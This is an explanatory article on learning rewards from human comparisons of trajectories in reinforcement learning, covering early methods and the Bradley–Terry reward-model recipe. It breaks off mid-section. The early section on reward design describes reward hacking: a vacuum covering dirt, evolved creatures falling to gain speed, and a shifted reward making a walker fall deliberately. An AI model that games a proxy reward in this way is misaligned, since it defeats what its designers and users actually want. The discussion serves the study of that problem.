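# Learning rewards from human feedback on whole trajectories in reinforcement learning

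## What does it mean to learn a reward from feedback on whole trajectories?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward before training begins.

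Another approach replaces the formula with human judgement. A person watches stretches of the agent's behaviour and says which of two is better, or how good a single one is. The program uses many such judgements to infer what it should aim for. When the judgements are comparisons, researchers call this preference-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a broader term that also covers ratings, corrections and other kinds of answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably.

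### A robot learning to walk

In the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard test task, the agent controls a simulated torso on two legs and tries to move it to the right without falling over. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation. Here the state is a list of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six leg joints, and nine velocities. The agent then chooses an action, which consists of six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each joint. The simulator computes where the body will be 0.008 seconds later, and the agent receives the new state.

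The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action or a probability distribution over actions. Before training, the network's parameters are random, and the robot falls over. Training adjusts these parameters.

A run of the walker lasts up to 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. It ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The sequence of states and actions in a run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, is called a trajectory. A segment is a shorter piece of a trajectory, such as the 125 steps in one second of walking.

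At every step the walker earns 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of its squared torques, which is a small charge for effort. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is the return:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, r is the reward function, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The return is a plain sum of rewards when γ is 1, and later rewards count for less when γ is smaller. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the chance events in a run. Algorithms for this search work with any reward function, whether or not it captures what the designer wanted.

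### Why rewards are hard to write

Much therefore depends on the formula, and a good one is hard to find. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) attributes the difficulty to four problems.

The best known problem is reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and may learn to cover the dirt up. An example involving walking comes from simulated evolution rather than reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Karl Sims, in work published in 1994, bred virtual creatures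 for their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve clever limbs, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into speed.

Skalse and colleagues also give a formal version. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that the proxy ranks π′ above π while the true reward ranks π above π′:

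J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Suppose a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of equal worth, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy rewarded cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, and omitted only the kitchen, no such reversal would exist. This definition is very strict. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one is constant.

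A proxy and a true reward are hackable in this sense if some change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Training may not produce such a change, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a hackable pair may still yield a policy that does well. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts with a proxy that the designer chose because it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving. Hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves the agent worse, by the true reward, than it was under the ordinary behaviour. A reward learned from people is also a proxy, so both definitions apply to it. In experiments, the formula built into a test task such as the walker's serves as the true reward, which researchers hide from the learner and use to measure performance.

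Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide the agent towards a solution, on top of those that define the goal. A walker that earned points only for crossing a distant line would earn none at first, so it would have nothing to learn from. The point for staying upright helps, but it also changes what counts as success. A walker that stands still for a full run collects 1,000 points from the bonus alone, while one that runs at two metres per second and falls after 300 steps collects about 900. The designer may or may not want that ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that shaping often makes a reward more open to hacking, because it rewards behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself.

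Some events should never happen, and the natural reward for them would be minus infinity. Wirth and colleagues cite a study of cancer treatment in which the event is the patient's death. Standard algorithms cannot handle an infinite penalty because every policy with any chance of the event would have the same expected return, which would not distinguish a small risk from a large one. Designers have to pick a finite number instead, and the choice is arbitrary. For the humanoid Unitree G1 robot, *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists a weight of −200 on what appears to be a penalty for ending a run early, compared with a weight of 1 for keeping to the commanded speed.

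The remaining problem is how to weigh several aims against each other. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* splits the walker's reward into forward speed and effort, and recovers the ordinary task by weighting them 1 and 0.001. With those weights, even full torque at all six joints subtracts only 0.006 points per step. If both weights were 1, it would subtract 6, far more than the bonus for staying upright, and the agent would have good reason to hardly move. Rewards for more realistic robots contain many more such weights. The expert-written reward for a four-legged robot used for comparison in *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has ten terms, and the walking reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 23. Nobody knows the right weights beforehand, so the designer guesses, trains a robot, looks at how it walks and guesses again. Chen and colleagues still describe this work as a major bottleneck.

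Human feedback eases some of these problems more than others. A person comparing two runs can weigh speed against smoothness by eye, and can prefer every run without a fall to every run with one, without putting a number on either judgement. But a method that converts these judgements into a numerical score still has finite penalties and fixed trade-offs, and the agent may exploit errors in that score just as it would exploit a badly written formula.

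### Judging actions and judging behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) rules out the most direct way to use human feedback, which is to have a person give the reward at every step. The agents in question need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so this would take too much of the person's time.

Earlier methods asked for feedback on single actions and tried to learn more from each signal. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict those signals and takes whichever action it expects the trainer to approve of most. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH, which treats a signal as a measure of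 how much better or worse the action was than the agent's current behavior, so a trainer may approve of an action from a clumsy agent but disapprove of the same action from a skilled one.

A trainer who gives feedback on actions roughly indicates which action she means. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer thereby removes a central difficulty of reinforcement learning, working out which of many past actions deserves the credit for a reward. But she has to keep watching and judge each action by its long-term effects, which requires knowing how things will turn out. Speed is a further obstacle. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, human signals typically arrive 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event that prompted them. The walker takes 25 to 100 steps in that time, so in a task this fast even action-level feedback can't single out one action, and the method must spread it over several.

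With feedback on whole behaviour, a person watches a complete trajectory, or a segment of one, and gives a single judgement. Wirth and colleagues consider this the least demanding kind of preference for the person, because she sees the outcome and doesn't have to predict it. She also doesn't need to understand torques or joint angles. For a version of the walker, for example, Christiano and colleagues told their judges to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by how high the centre was. The person doesn't need to be able to control the robot herself, which matters for bodies with too many joints for anyone to steer. She can answer at her own pace while the agent keeps training.

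However, feedback on whole trajectories reduces the number of answers people have to give by more than it reduces their effort. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) caution in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that a person may need more time and thought to watch two stretches of behaviour and choose between them than to react to one action, and that somebody has to decide how long the stretches should be.

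The main drawback of feedback on whole trajectories is that it doesn't show which steps led to the person's judgment. Suppose a walking robot puts a foot down badly at step 400, staggers, and falls at step 460. The person prefers another run in which the robot stayed up, but her answer doesn't single out step 400. As far as the learner can tell, the fault might lie in the 399 good steps before it. A choice between two full runs carries at most one bit of information about as many as 2,000 actions. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, and the method has to solve it without the trainer's help. Wirth and colleagues add a complication. If two trajectories start in different states, as segments cut from the middle of runs nearly always do, the person may have preferred one for its better starting position rather than for anything the agent did.

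### The learning loop

Most methods repeat four activities. The agent acts, at first with a random policy, to produce trajectories. The method selects some of them, often a pair, and asks a person to judge them. It fits a model to all the answers so far. Then it uses that model to improve the policy, usually with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and the new policy produces new trajectories to ask about. In some systems, including that of Christiano and colleagues, these activities run at the same time, so the agent never waits for the person.

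Repeating the cycle of feedback and training is useful because an untrained walking robot only falls, and a person comparing falls can convey little beyond which kind she dislikes least. She can express a preference about gait only after the robot has begun to take steps. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a drawback of this repetition, which is that the policy trains on a reward that keeps changing. Each round also uses part of the feedback budget, the number of answers the method may ask for, so the choice of questions matters.

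What the method fits to the answers can differ, and Wirth and colleagues sort the field by this choice.

A method may fit a policy directly, so that it is more likely to produce the trajectories people preferred than those they rejected. One version keeps a set of candidate policies, shows the person trajectories from two at a time, and ranks the policies by how often their trajectories are preferred. This version doesn't need a score for behaviour, but comparing two policies doesn't show how a third would rank, so the person must make more comparisons whenever new candidates appear.

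The agent may instead fit a model of the preferences themselves, which predicts which of two actions the person would favour in a given state. To choose an action, the agent counts the prediction for each pair as a vote and takes the action with the most votes. The model ranks actions but does not measure how much better one is than another. Voting also requires a list of separate actions, which the walker lacks because its torques vary continuously.

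The third option is a utility function, which assigns each trajectory τ a number U(τ) that should be higher for the trajectory the person prefers. Methods commonly compute this number as a sum over steps, U(τ) = U(s₀, a₀) + U(s₁, a₁) + …, usually without discounting, so that the person doesn't have to account for it when judging. Each step's utility then serves as a reward, and researchers often call the fitted function a reward model. To relate utilities to the person's preferences, many methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one trajectory grow exponentially with how much its utility exceeds the other's. Wirth and colleagues avoid calling what the method learns a reward, because it need not match any numbers the person has in mind, as long as it leads to the same best policy.

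A utility function can score new trajectories without further questions to the person, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on those scores. However, errors in the function carry over to the policy. Using a utility function also means assuming that the person can rank any two trajectories or call them equal, but someone torn between a fast, jerky walk and a slow, smooth one may not be able to do either. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, reward models have nonetheless become the dominant choice since 2017, though fitting policies directly has recently returned, especially in training language models.

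All of this assumes online learning, where the agent can keep acting and the person can keep giving feedback. In offline learning, the method must produce a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with human feedback on some of them, and cannot try anything out. This suits cases where practice is slow or dangerous, as with a physical robot that breaks when it falls. But if the learner overrates a way of walking that isn't in the recordings, it cannot try that gait and show the result to a person, who would have seen the mistake at once.

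## How did the first methods learn from comparisons of trajectories?

One of the first complete versions of the learning loop came from work on robot swarms. A swarm's goal concerns what many small robots do together, so it is hard for a designer to say what reward a single robot should get, and an expert can't take one robot's place to demonstrate the right behaviour. In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag proposed in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* that the expert only need recognise which attempts come closer to what she wants.

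In PPL, the robot runs a candidate policy in front of the expert, who ranks the run against all the others she has seen. A learning algorithm fits a utility function to that ranking. The robot then practises alone, using the function to score new policies, and picks one to demonstrate next. To be practical, the method had to make the robot competent within a few dozen to a couple of hundred demonstrations.

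### Describing a run by time shares

A utility function needs a description of each run, and PPL derives this from the robot's log of its own sensors and motors. The policy's own parameters, 121 numbers in a small neural network, are a poor choice because a tiny change in one of them may decide whether the robot turns left or right at an obstacle, which changes the rest of the run. Distance to the target would be much more informative, but a robot with no simulator and no map can't measure it.

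The robot has eight infrared sensors and two motors, so each time step adds ten numbers to the log. A clustering algorithm compares each new reading with the ones it has already stored. If the reading differs from every stored one by more than a threshold ε in at least one number, the algorithm stores it as a new sensorimotor state. Otherwise the reading counts as time spent in the stored states within ε of it. A threshold of 0.45 kept the number of states below 1,000. A run becomes a list of the fractions of time the robot spent in each state. When a later run adds a new state, the earlier runs get a zero for it.

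The description requires no knowledge of the task, but it discards the order of events. A robot that reaches the target and then wanders off gets the same description as one that wanders first and then stays at the target, if the shares match.

### The max-margin utility

PPL assumes that the utility of a run with time shares u is linear, J(u) = w·u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where each weight expresses how much time in that state adds to or takes away from the quality of the run. It finds the weights by solving this problem:

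minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w·uᵢ − w·uⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the expert ranked run i above run j.

Without the ξ terms, the constraints require each preferred run to score at least 1 higher than the other. Many weight vectors may satisfy these constraints, and the solution is the shortest one, which separates the runs by the widest margin relative to its length. The ξ terms, called slack, allow constraints to be violated, with a penalty set by C. Without slack, one inconsistent ranking could leave the problem with no solution.

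Suppose the robot knows three states: against a wall, on open floor and beside the target. Its first run has time shares u₁ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its second has u₂ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the expert prefers the second. The difference u₂ − u₁ is (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4), with squared length 0.42. Without slack, the shortest w that gives a gap of 1 is this difference divided by 0.42, or about (−1.19, 0.24, 0.95). The runs then score −0.69 and 0.31. A third run with u₃ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) scores 0.60, so the robot expects the expert to like it best, although she hasn't seen it. (With C = 1, the value in the 2011 experiments, accepting some slack is cheaper, and the weights shrink to the plain difference. The three runs keep their order.)

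The robot shows her the third run, and she ranks it below the second, perhaps because the robot kept bumping into the target. Solving the problem again without slack gives w ≈ (−3.33, 6.67, −3.33). After this one answer, time beside the target lowers a run's score instead of raising it. Akrour and colleagues expect such changes, since a state may matter early in training and lose its value later. The new weights also show a weakness of the linear form, because a linear function of time shares is always highest when all the time goes to the state with the largest weight. Here the highest-scoring run would never leave the open floor, which the expert never asked for. If she wants a balance between two states, no number of further comparisons will make this function rank that balance above both extremes.

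### Practice between demonstrations

To find its next policy, the robot makes seven random variations of its current best one, runs them, keeps the best and repeats. In the maze experiment it did this ten times between demonstrations, so it made about 70 runs for each one the expert had to judge. The robot scores each run by its utility plus a bonus for differing from every run already shown. It needs the bonus because undiscovered states have a weight of zero, so reaching them doesn't increase the utility.

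The method was meant for robots without simulators, but the experiments used a simulator, with a simulated teacher in place of the expert. In the maze, the teacher preferred runs that came closer to a target zone or reached it sooner. PPL reached the zone after 39 demonstrations on average, while a search that sent every candidate to the teacher, with no learned utility to filter out the bad ones, needed 140. In a task where two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, PPL needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as that search. When the researchers fitted the utility to the network's parameters instead of the time shares, PPL lost its advantage in the maze, which supports their choice of time shares.

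PPL did less well on a smaller test, a grid of 16 squares. It took about 30 demonstrations to find an optimal policy, while a method that ignored the preferences and only looked for novel behaviour took about 20. In a task that small, almost any varied search will find an optimal policy by chance.

### Choosing what to show next

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced PPL's novelty bonus with a criterion that, unlike the bonus, accounts for how much the robot would learn from the expert's answer. It also simplified the question, so that the expert says only whether the new run is better than the best one so far.

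Write u* for the best run so far. Many weight vectors agree with all her answers to date, and a candidate run u divides them into those that score it above u* and those that do not. The expected utility of selection averages, over all these vectors, the utility of whichever run would win:

EUS(u) = E[max(w·u, w·u*)]

A candidate gets a high value if it would be a large improvement under a good share of the vectors that are still possible. Computing the average exactly is infeasible with hundreds of states, so APRIL solves the max-margin problem twice, once as if the expert had preferred the candidate and once as if she had rejected it. Call the solutions w⁺ and w⁻, and let F be the minimised value of the objective. The approximation is

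AEUS(u) = (w⁺·u) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻·u*) / F(w⁻)

APRIL divides by F as a substitute for using the probability of each answer, because an answer that fits easily with the earlier ones leaves a wide margin and a small F. If a policy's runs vary, APRIL averages this value over several runs.

In the example above, before the expert has judged the third run, u* is u₂ and the candidate is u₃. The fit for "better" gives w⁺ ≈ (−1.67, −1.67, 3.33) with F ≈ 8.3. The fit for "worse" gives the w found earlier, with F ≈ 33.3. APRIL thus treats "better" as four times as likely, and the candidate's value is 1.83/8.3 − 0.33/33.3, or about 0.21. The robot would show the expert the candidate with the highest value. A candidate that visits a new state can also have a high value, since w⁺ may give that state a positive weight.

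The tests compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration of the task. One task was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after 7 rounds on average, and APRIL reached the same level after 15. The other task was a simulated 12-month cancer treatment in which the policy sets each month's drug dose. Inverse reinforcement learning needed 2 rounds on this task, and APRIL again needed 15. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not reach the same level on either task within the rounds allowed.

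APRIL was slower than the competing method, but it started without the expert trajectory that the other method was given. About 15 yes-or-no answers made up for the missing demonstration. However, the answers came from a program that made no errors. In the cancer task, the program picked the treatment that ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity, which builds in the kind of fixed trade-off that preferences should make unnecessary. In a separate test on artificial data, the approximation grew worse as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, and choosing questions at random became as effective.

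### Learning a policy or a ranking of actions

Other groups disagreed with this design on how much behaviour a person can sensibly judge at once and on what the learner should infer from the answers.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used comparisons of short runs, which they thought were easier to assess than whole solutions. The expert sees two runs from the same starting state, only 10 steps long in most tasks, and picks the one closer to the behaviour they have in mind. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert is thinking of a target policy with unknown parameters θ, and their learner maintains a probability distribution over θ instead of learning a utility.

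To connect answers to policies, the model measures the distance d(ξ, θ) between a run ξ and what policy θ would do from the same start. It adds up the differences in state and action at each step and averages over the chance events in the policy's runs. The probability that the expert prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ is then

P(ξ₁ preferred) = Φ((d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often she errs on close calls. Bayes' rule turns her answers into a distribution over policies, and a sampling algorithm draws candidates from it. The learner can use the same distribution to choose its questions. One strategy draws two policies and asks about them if their runs differ enough. A more expensive one generates many possible questions and selects the one whose answer should change the distribution most.

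On the mountain car, 50 questions chosen by the computationally heavier strategy worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The advantage was also large for balancing a pole on a cart. It nearly disappeared for balancing a bicycle and for the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, where 25 random questions were enough. Random questions were least efficient on tasks where many different policies behave almost identically, because the expert can't tell the two runs apart.

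These results depend on favourable conditions. The learner needs a simulator that it can start from any state, and a supply of sensible starting states. The bicycle had to start close to upright, because no policy can prevent a fall from most other positions. The "expert" was a program with a hand-designed target policy, and it produced its answers from the same formula that the learner assumed. Christiano and colleagues later questioned whether the approach could work with real human feedback. The formula itself gives reason for doubt, because it penalises a run that achieves the goal by a different route from the target policy's, and a person might well not penalise such a run.

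*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) used comparisons of trajectories to rank the actions available in each state. From a sampled state, a simulator takes one action and then follows the current policy to the end. It does the same for another action from that state, and the method compares the two trajectories. After several repetitions, if the trajectories from one action are preferred significantly more often, the method records that action as better in that state. A ranking algorithm learns from these records, the new policy chooses the top-ranked action in each state, and the process repeats.

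Learning from preferences between pairs of actions makes good use of partial information. An earlier method learned only from states in which one action clearly beat all others. On a pendulum-balancing task with nine actions, 27% of the sampled states met that condition, while 78% yielded at least one clear preference between two actions. On the mountain car task, the figures were 15% and 54%.

The framework also allows two trajectories to be incomparable. An earlier study of the simulated cancer treatment had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues used a rule on the same task that needs no such number. A treatment the patient survives is preferred to one that ends in death. If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other only if neither its peak toxicity nor its final tumour size is higher. Otherwise, the two are incomparable. The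 learned policy, which chose among four doses each month, had a better average rank for survival on 200 new simulated patients than any constant dose or a random choice of doses.

A person could not have replaced the rule in that experiment because there were too many comparisons to make. The four doses form six pairs, and the method compared ten pairs of trajectories for each pair of doses, so a single state required 60 comparisons. The training data came from the trajectories of 1,000 simulated patients.

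### Experts who make mistakes

APRIL assumed that people's answers were reliable. When its inventors, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, first tried it on a physical robot, they found that they could not ignore errors in the preferences (*On-board Robot Interactive Training*, 2013). Part of the difficulty was that two early runs may be equally bad, so they added a third answer, "neither better nor worse".

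In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive up to another robot with its lights on. They defined its 16 states by hand: five distances to the lights combined with three directions, plus one state for nothing in sight. After each run of 80 time steps, the expert touched the sensors at the front of the robot for "better" or at the back for "worse". All five training sessions produced a policy that reached the goal after five judgments. In one session, the expert mistakenly favoured a worse run at the third judgment or earlier, and "nothing in sight" received the highest weight of all the states at the third judgment. The robot recovered one round later. The researchers acknowledge that they were the fallible experts themselves.

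Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, developed the treatment of errors further. The feedback is still a comparison of a new run with the best so far, but the learner now keeps a distribution over utility weights and expects mistakes. Let z be the true difference in utility between the two runs. If z is larger than some threshold δ, the person always answers correctly. Below the threshold, her chance of being right falls in a straight line to one half at z = 0. The learner doesn't know δ, so it treats every value from 0 to a maximum M as equally likely and averages over them:

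P(correct) = ½ + (z / 2M)(1 + ln(M / z)), for 0 < z ≤ M

With M = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives a 67% chance of a correct answer and a difference of 0.5 gives 92%. The threshold may change from one answer to the next, so a single bad mistake doesn't rule out a utility that fits all the other answers.

In a grid world of 25 squares, the researchers varied both how error-prone the simulated teacher was and how error-prone the learner assumed it to be. When the learner overestimated the teacher's error rate, the teacher made more mistakes, because the learner updated its weights more slowly and so kept showing poor runs that were hard to tell apart. A human judge's error rate therefore depends partly on the learning method.

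The grid world took about 30 comparisons, the bicycle 15, and the pole on a cart only 2. Akrour and colleagues report that the method of Wilson and colleagues needed roughly 20 for the bicycle and 15 for the pole. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one method used long runs and the other short ones. The pole task was also made easier by its features. Nine of them described the pole's state, and the one nearest to the balanced position received the highest weight, so little was left to learn. Simulated teachers made the comparisons in all three tasks. Akrour and colleagues also trained Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons with 13 states and 24 with 20 states, but they do not specify who judged the runs.

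### Doing without a model of the world

Most of these methods relied on a simulator, or on an estimate of how actions change the state, to improve a policy between questions. For the pole on a cart, *Programming by Feedback* made this estimate from 33,000 recorded transitions. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) needed neither. Its agent collects ten trajectories in each round, uses its current utility function to pick a promising one, and asks for one comparison between that trajectory and the best so far. It then refits the utility function, treats it as a reward in each state, and improves the policy using only transitions it has experienced. A limit on how much the policy can change in one round keeps the agent's behaviour varied, so later questions remain informative.

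They fitted the linear utility in two ways, with a Bayesian method that took 80 to 150 seconds per fit and with a linear program that took less than a tenth of a second. The linear program keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and maximises the total gap between preferred and rejected trajectories, with violations counting double. For the first comparison in the example above, it would give w = (−1, 1, 1), so time on the open floor would count as much as time beside the target, even though the two runs spent almost the same time on the open floor.

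Despite its crudeness, the linear program did well on all four test tasks: a grid world, the bicycle, swinging up a pendulum and the acrobot. It beat *Programming by Feedback* on the grid world. On the acrobot it reached a median score of −211.3 after 15 rounds, against −385.2 for an earlier preference-based method. Wirth and colleagues concluded that elaborate ways of choosing what to explore might be unnecessary if the policy changes slowly enough. This challenges the reasoning behind APRIL, but in these tests every answer came from the hidden true reward and was free of error. On the acrobot the researchers also made sure that each training run included an informative comparison within three rounds, because a random policy seldom finishes the task and a teacher has no basis for preferring one failure to another.

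### Why the methods stayed small

All the learned utilities in this group were linear, so they could only be as good as their features. Researchers defined these by hand, as for the e-puck, or obtained them by clustering or by placing bell-shaped functions around observed states. None of these options scales well. Akrour and colleagues named the exponential growth in the number of clusters as the main limitation of PPL. For the walker of the previous section, dividing each of the 17 state variables into three ranges would give about 129 million combinations. A real gait would visit only a small fraction of them, but two runs of 1,000 steps might still share almost no states, and the learner could then infer little about a third run from comparing them.

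The tasks were correspondingly simple. The continuous tasks used by Akrour's group had four degrees of freedom, according to Christiano and colleagues, whose own had dozens. Christiano's group also replaced the linear utility with a neural network and used short clips instead of whole runs.

There is even less evidence about people. The only human judges these papers identify are the researchers who trained the e-puck, in five sessions of a few verdicts each. In the other experiments, a program usually gave the answers, most often without error and always by a clear criterion. The low query counts, from 2 to about 40, therefore show that a learner needs few answers when the features suit the task and the teacher is consistent, but not how many it would need from a person who is tired, undecided or new to the task.

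## How does one verdict on a trajectory become a reward for each step?

The neural networks that replaced the linear utilities need no hand-designed features, but they still have to learn a reward for each step from verdicts on whole segments. The standard method comes from Christiano and colleagues.

### From step rewards to a probability

Take two segments, A and B, and write r̂(s, a) for the reward that the network predicts for action a in state s. The recipe adds up the predicted rewards in each segment:

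R̂(A) = r̂(s₀, a₀) + r̂(s₁, a₁) + …

The Bradley–Terry model turns the two sums into the probability that the person prefers A:

P(A) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = R̂(A) − R̂(B)

The predicted probability depends only on the difference Δ. It is 50% when Δ is 0, 73% when Δ is 1, and 95% when Δ is 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

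Training then adjusts the network so that the person's actual answers become more probable. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −μ ln P(A) − (1 − μ) ln(1 − P(A))

Here μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if she chose B, and ½ if she called them equally good. The sum excludes pairs she can't compare. *Preference Comparisons*, from the documentation of imitation, an open-source library that implements the recipe, describes it as an ordinary two-way classification problem.

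Suppose each segment has two steps. The model predicts rewards of 0.5 and 0.2 for the steps in the segment the person chose, and 0.1 and 0.1 for those in the other. The sums are 0.7 and 0.2, so their difference Δ is 0.5. The model gives the person's choice a probability of about 0.62, and the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.47. If she had chosen the other segment, the loss would have been 0.97.

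The method assumes that people judge clips by their summed reward, regardless of when events happen in the clip. It also assumes that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in summed reward grows, so a single wrong answer on an obvious pair adds a lot to the loss. When Δ is 10, it adds 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05 and reduces the loss from the same mistake to about 3.

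### What a single comparison can teach

When the person chose A, the derivative of the loss with respect to R̂(A) is −(1 − P(A)). Because R̂(A) is an unweighted sum of the predicted rewards for the steps in A, the derivative with respect to each step's reward is the same. In the example, it is −0.38 for both steps of the preferred segment and +0.38 for both steps of the other.

Suppose each step's reward is a separate number, and training moves it by a tenth of the gradient. The preferred segment's rewards rise from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.54 and 0.24, and the other segment's rewards each fall from 0.1 to 0.06. The probability of the person's choice rises to 0.66, but the preferred segment's two rewards still differ by 0.3. If the person chose this segment for its first step and despite its second, the update has raised the reward for the mistake as much as the reward for the good move.

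Another comparison can correct this if it overlaps with the first. Suppose the two preferred steps are g and b, and the person now compares g followed by a third step with b followed by the same third step. She prefers the segment with g. The third step's reward cancels, so the gradient raises the reward for g and lowers the reward for b. After one more update of the same size, the reward for g is 0.58 and the reward for b is back to just under 0.20.

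Suppose there are L kinds of step, and for each comparison let d be the list of L numbers recording how many more times each kind occurs in A than in B. The model's prediction depends only on the dot product of d with the step rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes that, in a linear model of this kind, two sets of weights (here, the step rewards) predict the same choices exactly when their difference has a zero dot product with every d in the data. In general, then, the answers can determine all the weights only if the data contain L linearly independent lists. If a walking robot leans forward before every long stride, and never otherwise, each segment contains as many leans as long strides. Any division of the credit between the two then fits the answers equally well, however many comparisons the person answers.

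A neural network doesn't store a separate number for each step. Its parameters θ move by an amount proportional to

(1 − P(A)) × (Σ ∇r̂ over the steps of A − Σ ∇r̂ over the steps of B)

where ∇r̂ is the change in the predicted reward per unit change in θ. An update that raises the reward of one state also tends to raise it for similar states. This makes overlap possible for the walker, whose 17 continuous readings never repeat exactly. It also means that a harmless step may lose reward because it resembles a bad one.

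The comparisons must also connect the items to each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates a classical result for the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed set of items. The data determine the scores, up to a constant, if the comparison graph is strongly connected, which means that a chain of preferences leads from any item to any other. Suppose the person compares running clips with running clips and falls with falls, but never a run with a fall. Her answers then don't determine how far apart the two groups' scores are. A network can estimate the difference by extrapolating, but without support from the data.

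### What no number of comparisons can settle

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the score of a k-step segment by ck. If both segments have k steps, the difference between their scores stays the same, because the entries of every d in the lists above add up to zero. These comparisons therefore cannot be used to determine c.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step does no harm when all runs have the same length, because every policy gains the same amount. It can be disastrous when a run may end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world in which each step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the constant turns −1 into +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. For the walker, a constant can instead make it better to end the run early. Running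 at two metres per second earns about 3 points a step, or 3,000 in a full run. If every step earns 5 points less, the same run scores −2,000, while a robot that falls after 20 steps scores about −80. Both reward functions fit comparisons of equal-length clips equally well, but under the second the robot does best by falling over as soon as it can.

Comparing runs of different lengths would reveal the constant, but the more usual remedy is to make all runs equally long. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers do this partly because comparisons of equally long runs can't detect the constant. The imitation library raises an error by default if trajectories differ in length. Its documentation gives another reason, which is that the rule for ending a run leaks information about the reward. If runs ended when a walker fell, a reward model that had learned nothing and always output +1 would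 still teach the walker to stay upright, and an experimenter might credit the human feedback with the result.

The scale of the rewards is also open. A fuller version of the Bradley–Terry formula has a parameter β for how consistently the person chooses:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

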